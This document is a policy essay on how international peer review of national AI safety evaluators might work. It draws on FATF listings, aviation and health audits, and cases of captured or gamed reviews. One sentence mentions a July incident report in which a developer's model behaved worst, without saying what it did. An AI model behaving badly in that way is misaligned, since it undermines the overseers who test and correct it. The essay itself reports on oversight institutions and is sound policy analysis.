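| Published findings | Nuclear safety | Embarrassment at home and abroad | Some governments don't mind embarrassment |
| Recognition of results | Medicines inspection | Its companies avoid repeat tests abroad | Little hold over a state whose products everyone buys anyway |
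| Listing, with economic pressure | Financial crime | Foreign banks and investors may stay away | Other states have to bear some of the cost |

Withholding recognition is gentler than listing. If Japan doesn't trust British biology tests, it can keep running its own without accusing anyone. A listing is a public accusation, so governments will fight it, and it can hurt businesses that had nothing to do with the regulator's faults. Supporters of economic pressure reply that a state with a weak regime may not care about anything milder.

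### A proposal to make trade depend on certification

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how economic pressure might be applied to AI. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave individual companies to national regulators, so fewer foreigners would see developers' secrets. To earn a certificate, a state would have to write minimum standards into its law and show that it could reliably enforce them. A state without the necessary staff could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

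Participating states would use their trade laws to penalise an uncertified state. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from that state, and could also refuse to sell it specialised chips. Eventually a state might have to adopt these trade rules itself to keep its certificate, so a government that declined to enforce them would risk losing its own. That would address a common problem with international penalties, where each government waits for the others to bear the cost.

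Aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how each state oversees aviation and publishes that state's level of compliance. ICAO doesn't ground aircraft itself, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards.

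AI is harder to stop at a border than an aircraft is. A car part designed with help from an uncertified model looks like any other car part, so customs officers would have to rely on the supplier's declaration. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical products and that export controls would have to change.

A bigger problem is that the states with the most advanced AI also have the most market power. An airline ban works because a small country's airline needs access to American airports more than the United States needs the airline. But the leading models come from the United States and China, and a European government that barred American models would cut its own companies off from tools they use every day. The threat of a ban would be most credible against states that build little frontier AI, whose regimes matter least to everyone else. Chip controls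 would be more forceful, but only a few states could impose them, and those states would in effect decide whose certificate counted.

The proposal also leaves out AI built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence. Trager and colleagues chose this limit because arms control is slow and companies do most frontier development. But rival states may worry most about the excluded systems, and a government could avoid certification by moving a project into its defence ministry.

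Finally, certification requires an agreed minimum standard with a clear line between passing and failing. Evaluation methods are probably too unsettled to justify a trade ban on a state that falls just below that line. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), one of the models for the proposal, relied on peer pressure for eleven years before it started listing states in 2000. AI certification could likewise begin with published verdicts and recognition, and add trade penalties once reviewers had shown they could tell good regimes from bad ones.

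Trager and colleagues support trade penalties by citing research showing that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their intended effects. That may be partly because governments find trade treaties easier to keep. The FATF's record is a closer test because the FATF reviews whole national systems and has put economic pressure on the weak ones for more than two decades.

### How the Financial Action Task Force rates and lists states

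The G7 countries founded the FATF in 1989 to combat money laundering, and it later took on the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. Together with nine regional bodies, it reviews almost every country. Assessors rate a state's laws against 40 recommendations, from "compliant" down to "non-compliant". They also rate its effectiveness, from "high" to "low", on 11 outcomes, such as how well it supervises banks and whether criminals can hide behind anonymous companies. According to the FATF, the state must prove to the assessors that its system works.

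A FATF evaluation takes up to 18 months. The FATF's president appoints the assessors, and the assessed state has no say. The assessors spend about four months reviewing the state's laws and then visit the country to look for results. The state can comment on the draft report and meet the assessors, but the assessors decide on the text and the proposed ratings.

The report then goes to the plenary, a meeting of FATF members held three times a year. Members can overrule the assessors only by consensus, and the assessed state has no vote. A single member that agrees with the assessors can therefore keep a bad rating in place. An AI scheme should copy this rule, because under a simple majority vote a state with enough allies could get a bad rating overturned.

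The FATF can place states with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists. Those on the grey list have agreed to fix their faults under closer monitoring. The blacklist is for high-risk states, and the FATF calls on its members to take precautions against them. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) reported in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* that four countries left the grey list on 30 October 2026, while Vietnam received a warning for slow reform. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar remained on the blacklist, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

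The FATF changed its review process for the current round, which began in 2024, as it describes in *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance*. The cycle now lasts six years, down from an average of ten in earlier rounds. Assessors focus more on effectiveness and on each country's biggest risks. States also receive a list of key actions to complete within three years, as FATF (2026) explained when it adopted reports on Canada and Türkiye. If they miss the deadline, the FATF may name them publicly, according to AMLP Forum's *FATF’s fifth round procedures introduce a risk-based, time-sensitive evaluation cycle*.

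Even the new round is slow by AI standards. Latvia was the first country reviewed under the new method. Assessors visited in November 2024, but the report came out 15 months later, in February 2026, according to eucrim's *MONEYVAL sixth round mutual evaluation report on Latvia*.

### Large economies and small ones

The newest report covers the United States, which assessors visited in March 2026, according to FATF (2026). PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) describes the gaps they found in corporate transparency and in the regulation of professionals outside finance. Pycraft (2026), in *FATF US evaluation 2026*, reports that the country received the lowest rating, "low", for transparency about company ownership. The FATF placed it in enhanced follow-up, which requires more frequent progress reports but is much milder than a listing. This shows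 that peer reviewers can give a powerful state a bad rating, but not that other states would punish it.

The lists consist mostly of poorer countries. In June 2025 they included twelve African countries and three jurisdictions from the Global North, according to Insight Threat Intel's *Greylisted and Red Flags*. *Do Things Fall Apart?* (2024) argues that listing affects developing countries disproportionately and that the process has implicit biases.

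Poorer countries also tend to get worse ratings, so the make-up of the lists doesn't prove bias. In *No Country for Dirty Money?*, Fracassi, Lee and Roukny found that wealth and population were the main predictors of a country's scores. A doubling of income per person was associated with a rise of 0.16 to 0.27 points on a four-point scale. A good system has large fixed costs, and a small country has fewer taxpayers to cover them. Bias in the ratings could produce the same pattern, and these correlations can't show which explanation is right.

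A weak rule in a large financial centre may let through more criminal money than a very bad system in a small economy. An AI peer review scheme should therefore focus mostly on states that host frontier developers or whose test results other governments rely on. Listing a small state because its evaluator has only four staff would do little for safety if no frontier developer works there.

### Whether listing does economic damage

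Many officials believe that a listing scares away banks and investors. The political scientist Julia Morse published the best-known evidence for this in 2019, estimating that cross-border bank lending to listed countries fell by about 14%.

Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, re-ran the models behind that estimate. In the finished version of their study, they report that missing data had reduced the sample from 47 listed countries to ten. With a fuller sample of 2,680 quarterly observations instead of 656, the fall shrank to 2–3% and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no consistent harm to portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

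To find out why, Case-Ruchala and Nance interviewed experts on how banks screen customers. Banks work with dozens or hundreds of lists, and many also buy detailed information on individual clients, so a warning about a whole country adds little. The researchers concluded that governments reform partly because of a "rational myth", the expectation of financial damage that rarely comes.

Their results are less conclusive than they appear. They also used a newer method, designed for cases where countries join a list at different times. Its 95% range for bank lending runs from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 26%, so it can't rule out Morse's 14%. Their simpler model gives a much narrower range, but they question the reliability of that kind of model.

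Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, came to the opposite conclusion. They studied 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list, using two methods. One used machine learning to choose which other economic influences to control for, and the other looked for a sudden change at the date of listing. Inflows of money fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, with the losses concentrated in emerging and developing economies. Only 40–70% of the loss reversed when a country left the list.

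The second method separates the effects of the listing from those of a country's long-standing weaknesses well, but other events in the same quarter could distort its results. The data also cover only formal channels, so some of the missing money may have moved through informal transfers or cryptocurrency. On balance, grey-listing probably harms financial flows somewhat, at least in poorer countries, though less than many officials fear.

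An exaggerated threat can work as long as officials believe it. But an AI body could not count on being believed, because it would have no record of punishing anyone, and officials might stop fearing a listing once one had no visible consequences. Customers might also behave like the banks in Case-Ruchala and Nance's interviews. A hospital choosing an AI model would probably look at that model's test results before considering the reputation of the country that tested it.

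### Whether reviews change laws

States may respond to the review itself as well as to a listing. People who say that peer review "works" may mean that it changes laws, changes what officials do, or reduces harm. Of these three effects, the evidence is best for changes to laws.

According to FATF (2022), 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented its 40 recommendations by 2022, up from 36% in 2012. The FATF credits its reviews for the increase. However, this is only a before-and-after comparison, and many governments might have passed the required laws anyway, for example because of scandals or pressure from the United States. The FATF had also revised its requirements in between.

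Fracassi and colleagues provide better evidence by looking at when the changes happened. The FATF sets the order of its reviews at the start of each round and mostly follows the order of the previous round, so a country's turn has little to do with its current politics or economy. Average scores rose by 0.34 to 0.44 points in the roughly three years of FATF monitoring between a review and its follow-up report. They rose by only 0.07 points in the seven or so years before the next review, less than a tenth of the earlier yearly rate.

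So many governments are unlikely to have independently chosen to reform just after their reviews. However, the FATF's own network awards the scores, and it updates the standard between rounds. A state that improved steadily could get a flat score because the requirements had become stricter. Stricter requirements probably exaggerate the contrast but are unlikely to explain all of it.

Nuclear follow-up missions provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Returning teams usually find that the host has dealt with most of the original recommendations. But governments choose whether to invite them back, and those that have done nothing have less reason to do so. Reviewers may also close a recommendation before the work is finished, so a high closure rate shows only that states willing to be reviewed again have formally addressed the recommendations. There is also no comparison group to show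 what these states would have done without the first mission.

Closure rates measured at follow-up missions leave out states that have not hosted one. In 2007 an IAEA team told Japan to clarify the roles of its two nuclear safety bodies. Japan had not hosted a follow-up mission by the time of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, and it replaced both bodies only in 2012. An AI scheme should therefore report its closure rate as a share of all recommendations, including those to states that never invited the team back.

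### Whether reviews change practice

Countries score much worse in FATF assessments for effectiveness than for their laws. In 2022, 52% of the countries the FATF had assessed had adequate laws on company ownership, but only 9% were substantially effective at making ownership transparent. 10% supervised banks and other businesses effectively. Of 120 countries, 97% had low or moderate ratings for how well the private sector prevented money laundering. The FATF complained that many countries took a "tick box" approach to passing laws and did not focus on results.

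In these figures, the FATF had updated the ratings for laws to include improvements since the assessors' visits, but it took the effectiveness ratings from the original reports. A country that passed a new law and started to supervise its banks properly two years after the visit would get credit for the law but not for the supervision. The effectiveness figures describe well what assessors found when they arrived, but they cannot show what the reviews achieved afterwards. Comparing them with the updated ratings for laws is therefore unfair to the reviews, because it makes it look as if they produce laws that nobody applies.

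To measure the effect of a review, researchers need to compare reviewed countries with similar ones that were not under review. Fracassi and colleagues matched each reviewed country with five others of similar wealth, population and earlier scores. None of the five had a review from two years before the reviewed country's report to four years after it. The number of money-laundering cases that the authorities detected rose by 31% in the reviewed countries relative to the matched countries.

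This is the best evidence that reviews change what officials do, and it is fairly persuasive. Yet more cases don't necessarily mean better policing, because officials who expect assessors may open a lot of easy ones. The FATF is evidently aware of this problem, since its new method tells assessors to focus on the biggest risks and not just on areas where investigations and convictions come more easily. An AI evaluator could similarly inflate its record by running twice as many simple tests in the year of its review. Reviewers should therefore count the serious flaws the evaluator found and check how quickly somebody acted on them.

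Reviews also had side effects on trade and investment. Cross-border trade fell by an average of 3.7% over the four years after a review, and by the third and fourth years it was about 10% below its earlier level. Foreign direct investment rose by 8.1%. Fracassi and colleagues suggest that trade fell because stricter checks add a cost to every shipment, while investment rose because an investor makes one large decision and values a trustworthy system. Trade fell less where the review brought a country's rules closer to those of its trading partners. If AI follows this pattern, developers will tolerate stricter testing more readily when several states adopt the same tests.

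None of this evidence shows how peer review would work without penalties. The reviewed countries knew that a bad report could lead to a listing, and the study measures the combined effect of review and possible listing. A purely advisory AI review might achieve less.

Reviewers can also ask for changes that the officials under review have no power to make. In *Reassessing Structural, Contextual Constraints in FATF Evaluations*, Federici found that the FATF's reports on Argentina, Brazil and Mexico treated important domestic constraints as background rather than as causes of poor results, which led to unrealistic expectations. Three reports can't establish how common the problem is, but it is easy to imagine in AI. If a national evaluator loses its engineers because civil-service pay is too low, reviewers should recommend higher pay to the finance ministry. If they tell the evaluator to improve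 its elicitation instead, they will have to repeat the recommendation two years later.

### Whether reviews reduce harm

Governments fight money laundering to reduce the crimes behind it. Fracassi and colleagues found no measurable effect on corruption, bribery, fraud, drug prices, overdoses or human trafficking in the four years after a review. They warn against reading this as proof of failure, because crime data are poor, four years may be too short, and better policing can raise recorded crime even as actual crime falls.

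Criminals may also move their business to a country with weaker rules. In a comparison between countries, that would make the reviewed country look better and its neighbours look worse, even though total crime had not changed. Developers of dangerous AI could move too, so a scheme that reviewed only a few states might improve those states' records without making the world safer.

The evidence on terrorism is weaker still. Insight Threat Intel describes doctoral research that compared FATF listings with the number of attacks, deaths and injuries in each country. Three years after a listing, terrorism was still increasing. The result was statistically significant in seven of eight models, though Insight Threat Intel calls it preliminary.

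The FATF lists countries partly because they are bad at stopping terrorist financing, so many of them were probably heading for more attacks anyway. Because of this selection effect, it would be a mistake to conclude that listing causes terrorism, or even that it fails to reduce it. A fair test would compare listed countries with unlisted countries that had equally serious problems.

Selection can also hide a benefit of listing. If the threat of listing works, the countries that fear it most will reform in time to avoid it. The countries that are listed will then be those that couldn't or wouldn't change, so a study of listed countries will miss the successes.

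#### Health: scores and the pandemic

Since 2016, the World Health Organization has organised voluntary Joint External Evaluations, in which foreign experts and national officials score a country's ability to prevent, detect and respond to health emergencies. COVID-19 gave researchers an unusually large test of this form of peer review, because they could check whether countries with high scores did better in the pandemic.

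On the whole, countries with higher evaluation scores did not fare better against COVID-19. In 2020 Najmul Haider and colleagues found no correlation between the scores and how quickly countries detected the disease or how many people died. A much larger analysis by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, published in *The Lancet* in 2022, covered 177 countries up to September 2021. It found no meaningful association between infection or fatality rates and the evaluation scores or similar measures of preparedness. People's trust in their government and in one another was a better predictor.

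The simple comparison is somewhat biased against the evaluations. Countries with high scores tend to be rich, so they have older populations and keep better records of deaths, both of which make their death rates look worse. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues corrected for age and unrecorded deaths, and found that better-prepared countries had suffered fewer excess deaths. But they measured preparedness with the Global Health Security Index, which researchers compile from public information, and not with the peer reviewers' scores.

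These studies also tested whether the scores predict outcomes, which is different from whether a review improves those outcomes. A review could save lives by leading every country to buy better laboratories, even if the scores didn't predict which country would do best. Accurate scores would also be useful to allies even if no government acted on them.

The most likely explanation for the poor predictions is that the evaluations measured capacity but not whether leaders would use it. The United States scored well in 2016 and later had one of the highest COVID-19 death rates among rich countries. Reviewers of AI regimes could make the same mistake if they gave high marks for skilled staff and good equipment without checking whether ministers had acted on an unwelcome result.

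#### Aviation: scores and accidents

Aviation looks like a better place to test peer review because investigators record almost every airline accident. Regions with low average ICAO scores, notably Africa, have tended to have higher accident rates. This pattern is consistent with the audits measuring real differences in oversight, but poorer countries also have older aircraft and worse-equipped airports, so it doesn't show that better oversight, let alone the audit, prevents accidents.

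Accidents are also too rare to test a single country's audit score. Airlines worldwide have roughly two or three accidents per million departures. At 2.5 per million, a country whose airlines have 40,000 departures a year would average one accident a decade. If a successful audit halved the risk, it would average one every two decades. Ten years without an accident would be unremarkable in either case. Researchers would therefore have to pool data from many countries over many years, and aircraft and training would also have improved during that time.

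Harm can also occur far from the regulator that failed to prevent it. A Boeing 737 MAX flown by an Indonesian airline crashed in 2018, and another flown by an Ethiopian airline crashed in 2019, killing 346 people in total. A design flaw contributed to both crashes, and the American regulator had approved the design. Counting accidents by the airline's country would worsen the safety records of Indonesia and Ethiopia but not that of the United States.

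AI would have an extreme form of this problem, since people worldwide use models that one country's evaluator tested. To judge an evaluator by results, reviewers would have to trace incidents back to the state that tested the model, wherever the damage occurred. They could also record near misses, such as a dangerous ability that users discovered before anyone exploited it, because these should be more common than disasters.

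### How AI reviewers could collect better evidence

The evidence that peer review works is strongest for its effects on laws, moderate for its effects on practice and weak for its effects on harm. It would have been better if the organisers of existing schemes had planned for a fair comparison from the start, because once every country has been reviewed, researchers can only look for accidents of timing, as Fracassi and colleagues did.

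An AI scheme could easily avoid this because it would have too few reviewers to visit every state at once. If the International Network's ten founding members joined, they could draw lots to decide which five to review in the first year and which five in the second. All ten would take a proficiency test before the first review and again at the end of the first year. Because the order would be random, richer or more enthusiastic states would be no more likely than others to be in the first group.

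There are 252 ways to choose five members out of ten, so if the reviews made no difference, the chance that the five reviewed members would show the five largest improvements is 1 in 252, or about 0.4%. Such a result would be good evidence that reviews improve testing. But with only ten members, a modest benefit could easily go unnoticed, and those in the second group might improve early because they knew reviewers were coming.

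The members should also compare how long each government takes to act on a dangerous finding, since a proficiency test measures only skill. They would need to start recording the dates of findings and actions before the draw, using the same definition of "acted" in every country. Otherwise, an apparent improvement in the first group might only reflect better record-keeping.

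## How reviews are captured and gamed, and what limits it

A government that could lose money or reputation because of a review has a reason to influence the result. Some influences affect the result long before reviewers arrive, while the national evaluator is still deciding what to write about a developer's model.

### An evaluator that depends on goodwill

An evaluator that sees unreleased models only with the developer's permission could lose access to the next model if its report on the current one offends the developer. Even without a threat, its staff may call a serious flaw moderate or hold the report back until after the launch.

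The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. According to Computer Weekly, a committee of MPs was concerned in 2024 about reports that AISI could not get some models before release. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* says the government promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, though with the aim of strengthening its voluntary role. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed the lack of legal power to obtain models as one of ten gaps. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

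The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) became less certain of access to new models in September. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic had released a model without going through the institute for the first time. OpenAI let AISI test its Astra model at about the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI launched three more models on 22 September, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes a second setback for AISI that month. The White House had asked both companies to wait for an American review before AISI tested their models. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that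 some people in Britain feared Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models.

AISI therefore seems to have lost access because of a foreign government's policy, not because it had annoyed a developer. It had published its report on the July incident, in which Anthropic's previous model behaved worst, about a month before the Mythos 5.1 release, but nothing published suggests that Anthropic retaliated. Still, AISI's staff now know that they can lose access within weeks, and this may affect how they write their next report.

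Defenders of the voluntary arrangement can point to results that depended on companies' goodwill, such as AISI's access to the first Mythos and its discovery of flaws in GPT-5. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models. AISI's July incident report also named two companies it depends on and counted their models' actions, which a timid institute would probably have avoided. However, outsiders see only the findings that AISI publishes.

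One sign of capture is a finding that becomes milder after the developer comments, without any new evidence. Reviewers can check for this by comparing the first draft on file with the final version. They can also compare the evaluator's reports on closed models with its reports on open models, which anyone can download, so their developers cannot cut off access. Suppose the evaluator called 12 of 20 flaws serious in open models and 5 of 20 in closed models. The closed models may have had milder flaws, so the reviewers should remove the names and grade all 40 again. If the difference disappears, the evaluator has been too lenient with the companies it depends on for access.

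A legal right to obtain models would limit this kind of capture but could reduce cooperation. Companies that lend engineers and answer questions the same day when they volunteer may hand over only what the statute lists when compelled. Most leading developers are also based in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges.

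Publicity would be an easier remedy. In 2024 MPs asked AISI to name the models it had tested, summarise the results and disclose whether it had requested changes, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK’s unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. If AISI published this information after each release, along with the names of any models it asked for and didn't get, a developer could still refuse access, but the refusal would be public. Some companies would resent being named, and AISI might lose a little goodwill. Nguyen and colleagues suggest agreements that commit companies to provide both money and access for several years, so that they cannot quietly withdraw.

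### Shared staff and shared money

Evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group of people. A tester who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason not to annoy it. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and showed much of the same leniency to other firms that might have hired them.

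Job prospects can also make people more careful. Elisabeth Kempf (2020) found that credit-rating analysts who later moved to investment banks had been more accurate than their colleagues. An AI developer might likewise want to hire the tester who found the most flaws. The evidence supports rules for particular conflicts of interest more than a general ban on such moves.

In a well-documented case of shared staff in safety regulation, the American aviation regulator authorised some Boeing employees to do part of its certification work. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A congressional committee made the figures public after the two 737 MAX crashes. Peer reviewers could run a similar anonymous survey of an evaluator's testers before each visit.

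In Britain, Matt Clifford, formerly the prime minister's AI adviser, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the MP Chi Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". She asked whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by having the person stand aside. ARIA does not test models, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to work with ARIA on research such as AI verification.

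Strict rules against testing a former employer's models would leave a small evaluator with too few testers. The American evaluator has about 30 staff and a budget of less than $15 million a year, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. If eight of the 30 had come from one developer, only 22 could test its models, and the eight might include the best testers. A former Anthropic researcher was due to become the evaluator's director until the administration changed its plan, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). A reasonable compromise is to bar staff from testing a former employer's models for two years and require them to report any job negotiations immediately.

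Funding can also bias judgements. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded AI evaluators to credit-rating agencies paid by the companies they rate. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's continued to charge investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) found that between those dates, Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, its ratings rose, which closed the gap.

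In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a remedy in an experiment on 473 factories. For about half of them, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories polluted less.

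Developers could therefore help pay for AI evaluation as long as they don't choose the evaluator and somebody repeats a sample of the tests. Nguyen and colleagues would go further and keep industry money out of standard-writing, but would let companies pay for shared testing tools. Repeat tests would use scarce staff time, so an evaluator that repeated a tenth of its work would have to test fewer new models or hire more people.

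### When ministers lean on the evaluator

A developer that cannot persuade the testers may appeal to ministers, who may want a national company to launch on time. Ministers may also have their own reasons to control the results. Reviewers therefore need to know whether politicians can change or suppress a finding.

The American evaluator, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has been moving closer to the White House. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to report to the president's science and cybersecurity chiefs. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according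 to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

None of these reports shows that anyone altered a test result. The move might even make the evaluator more effective, because an official who works near the president may be harder to ignore. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that nobody in the federal government or at the developers was legally required to listen to the evaluator.

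Reviewers should look more closely when the testers begin answering to someone else without a change in the law. The state could give the evaluator's director a fixed term, log every request from a minister about a particular model, and let the evaluator publish its findings without permission. But ministers may stop consulting an evaluator they can't influence.

### Reviewers who will be reviewed in turn

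Peer reviewers have a conflict of interest that ordinary inspectors don't. A British expert who marks Japan harshly this year may expect a Japanese expert to mark Britain harshly next year. Governments also want to stay on good terms with their allies, whether or not they expect a favour in return.

The best evidence on how peer reviews are captured and gamed comes from the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members examine one another's human rights records every few years. States make recommendations, and the reviewed state accepts or merely "notes" each one. At Tunisia's review in April 2008, most of the delegations that spoke praised its record. Less than three years later, Tunisians overthrew their president after mass protests against repression.

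Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten (2018) analysed tens of thousands of recommendations that states made to each other in the UN's Universal Periodic Review of human rights. States were more lenient towards their strategic partners, but those partners accepted their criticism more often than very similar criticism from states with weaker ties. Terman and Joshua Byun (2022) found that governments press rivals on sensitive matters that threaten a regime's power, and raise safer topics with friends. A count of criticisms could therefore look balanced even when friends had avoided all the important topics.

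These findings suggest that other governments should read a report differently depending on who wrote it. With some invented but plausible rates, Bayes' theorem gives the following:

| Reviewer | Reports a serious fault in a weak regime | Reports one in a sound regime | Effect of a reported fault | Effect of a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 30% | 2% | Odds that the regime is weak × 15 | Odds that it is sound × 1.4 |
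| Rival | 90% | 60% | Odds that the regime is weak × 1.5 | Odds that it is sound × 4 |

Criticism from a friendly country and approval from a rival are both informative because each goes against the reviewer's interest. A team with reviewers from both kinds of country can provide both, if its members record their ratings separately before discussing them.

Bias also depends on how the review is organised. Valentina Carraro, Thomas Conzelmann and Hortense Jongen (2019) surveyed and interviewed participants in five peer reviews, including the one on human rights. The pressure participants felt from other governments and the public varied widely. The design of the review and participants' acceptance of pressure as legitimate explained the differences better than the policy area or participants' expertise did. This is encouraging for AI because states can choose the design, but the study measured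 participants' perceptions, not whether their verdicts were correct.

The human rights studies provide stronger evidence that friendship produces leniency than that states trade favours. An AI scheme could still easily prevent direct trades by never letting two states review each other in the same cycle. The International Network's ten founding members form 45 pairs. If only one member of each pair may review the other, each assessed state has four or five possible reviewing states instead of nine. If each reviewing state offers three experts, the pool is 12 to 15 people, just enough for a team of ten after a few objections or illnesses.

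Leniency toward allies would show up as a pattern over several reviews. With ten reviewers and nine criteria, each review produces up to 90 marks. After five reviews, the secretariat could compare the marks each state's experts gave to allies with the marks other experts gave to the same regimes. Experts might mark more cautiously if they expected their governments to see the comparison, so the secretariat should publish only the averages for each state.

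### Preparing for the visit

Staff often work better while somebody is watching. Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena (2017) studied surprise inspections at nearly 2,000 American hospitals. Of the patients admitted during an inspection week, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the weeks before and after. Although better care isn't cheating, the inspectors saw a slightly better hospital than most patients did. Reviewers of AI safety regimes announce their visits months ahead, so they should expect a larger effect.

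The assessed state can also improve its result more deliberately:

| What the state does | What gives it away | Countermeasure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves its classified testing or a ministry out of the scope | Important decisions happen in a body the team may not visit | Put "limited scope" in the report's title and beside each verdict | Some states may not join |
| Offers its best files | Offered files have fewer defects than randomly drawn ones | Let reviewers draw the files before the state objects to any | The state has to clear many files that nobody reads |
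| Rehearses its staff | Several people use the same phrases, or cannot produce a record to support an answer | Choose interviewees that morning, including junior staff | Testers lose working time, and nervous staff may give a false impression |
| Passes a law just before the visit | Nobody has yet used the new power | Give credit for the law at once, but for effectiveness only after officials have used it | Real reforms get full credit late |
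| Gets findings softened in the plenary, where members adopt the report | The final rating is better than the one the assessors proposed | Publish both ratings and the reason for the change | States will put more pressure on the assessors beforehand |

Countries have an incentive to pass new laws before a review by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which gives credit for a law that takes effect before its assessors' visit ends. The FATF limits the benefit by rating effectiveness separately. In a review of an AI regime, a new legal power to demand models could improve the country's rating for technical compliance, but reviewers should then ask to see the first demand made under that power.

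Softened findings are harder to judge because some of the changes are corrections. FATF delegates from Mexico and the United States have described persuading other members that a domestic law the assessors had considered non-compliant came closer to the standard than it seemed. They may well have been right. If the secretariat publishes the assessors' proposal and the argument that changed it, experts elsewhere can judge whether the change was justified.

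States can also exploit shared tests by reporting implausibly wide margins of error, which is why the organiser needs to set a maximum.

### Doing Business and the people who compile the scores

Honest reviewers are little help if someone changes their scores afterwards. A secretariat depends on governments for money and cooperation, and its senior managers may care more about good relations with a large member state than about the accuracy of one score.

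This happened at the World Bank. From 2003 its *Doing Business* reports measured how easy each country's rules made it to run a company, and the annual ranking became famous. Bank staff compiled the index, so it was not a peer review, but governments had similar reasons to care about the result. The Bank suspended it in August 2020 after staff reported irregularities in the data. Its own review found errors affecting four countries:

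| Country and edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates, 2020 | 16 | 16 |
| Azerbaijan, 2020 | 34 | 28 |

The law firm WilmerHale investigated how the errors had arisen and reported in September 2021. Staff working on the 2018 edition had expected China to fall seven places. The Bank was negotiating a capital increase at the time, and China's support mattered. WilmerHale found that aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, had pressured the team. The team then changed some of China's data, and the country's rank stayed at 78. Georgieva, who by then headed the International Monetary Fund (IMF), denied wrongdoing, and the IMF's board kept her in the post after its own inquiry. The Bank abolished *Doing Business* on the day it published WilmerHale's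 findings.

The changes were small enough to look like ordinary corrections. Their timing and direction showed that they were not, since staff had already calculated China's rank and then looked for data points that would raise it. WilmerHale reported that staff feared retaliation, which helps explain why the irregularities took so long to come out. The Bank also sold some governments advice on improving their scores, so some of the countries it rated were paying customers.

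An AI secretariat could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the proposed verdicts before any manager or government sees them, then log each later change with a name and a reason. The log would discourage some legitimate corrections, because few officials would want their name beside a change that helped a powerful country. Staff would also need a way to report pressure to someone outside the secretariat. The secretariat should not sell advice to states it reviews, though it would lose income and weaker states would lose a knowledgeable adviser.

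### Secrecy used as a shield

A state can call an embarrassing fact sensitive, and reviewers who can't read the document have trouble telling whether it is.

In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, killing nine people. Three widows sued the government and asked for the accident report. The air force refused on grounds of national security, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal in *United States v. Reynolds* without reading the report. In 2000 a victim's daughter found a declassified copy, which described maintenance failures and revealed nothing significant about the secret equipment. The families went back to court, but judges held that the air force could still have had a reasonable security concern at the time. People disagreed about the air force's motive for withholding the report even after they could read it in full.

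Outsiders face the same difficulty with CAISSI today. In June officials told it to pause public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not published the testing framework it finalised in August. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered and whether it allowed developers to share them with foreign governments. Parts of a framework for testing hacking abilities may need to stay secret, but publishing its rule on sharing models with allies would do little to help hackers.

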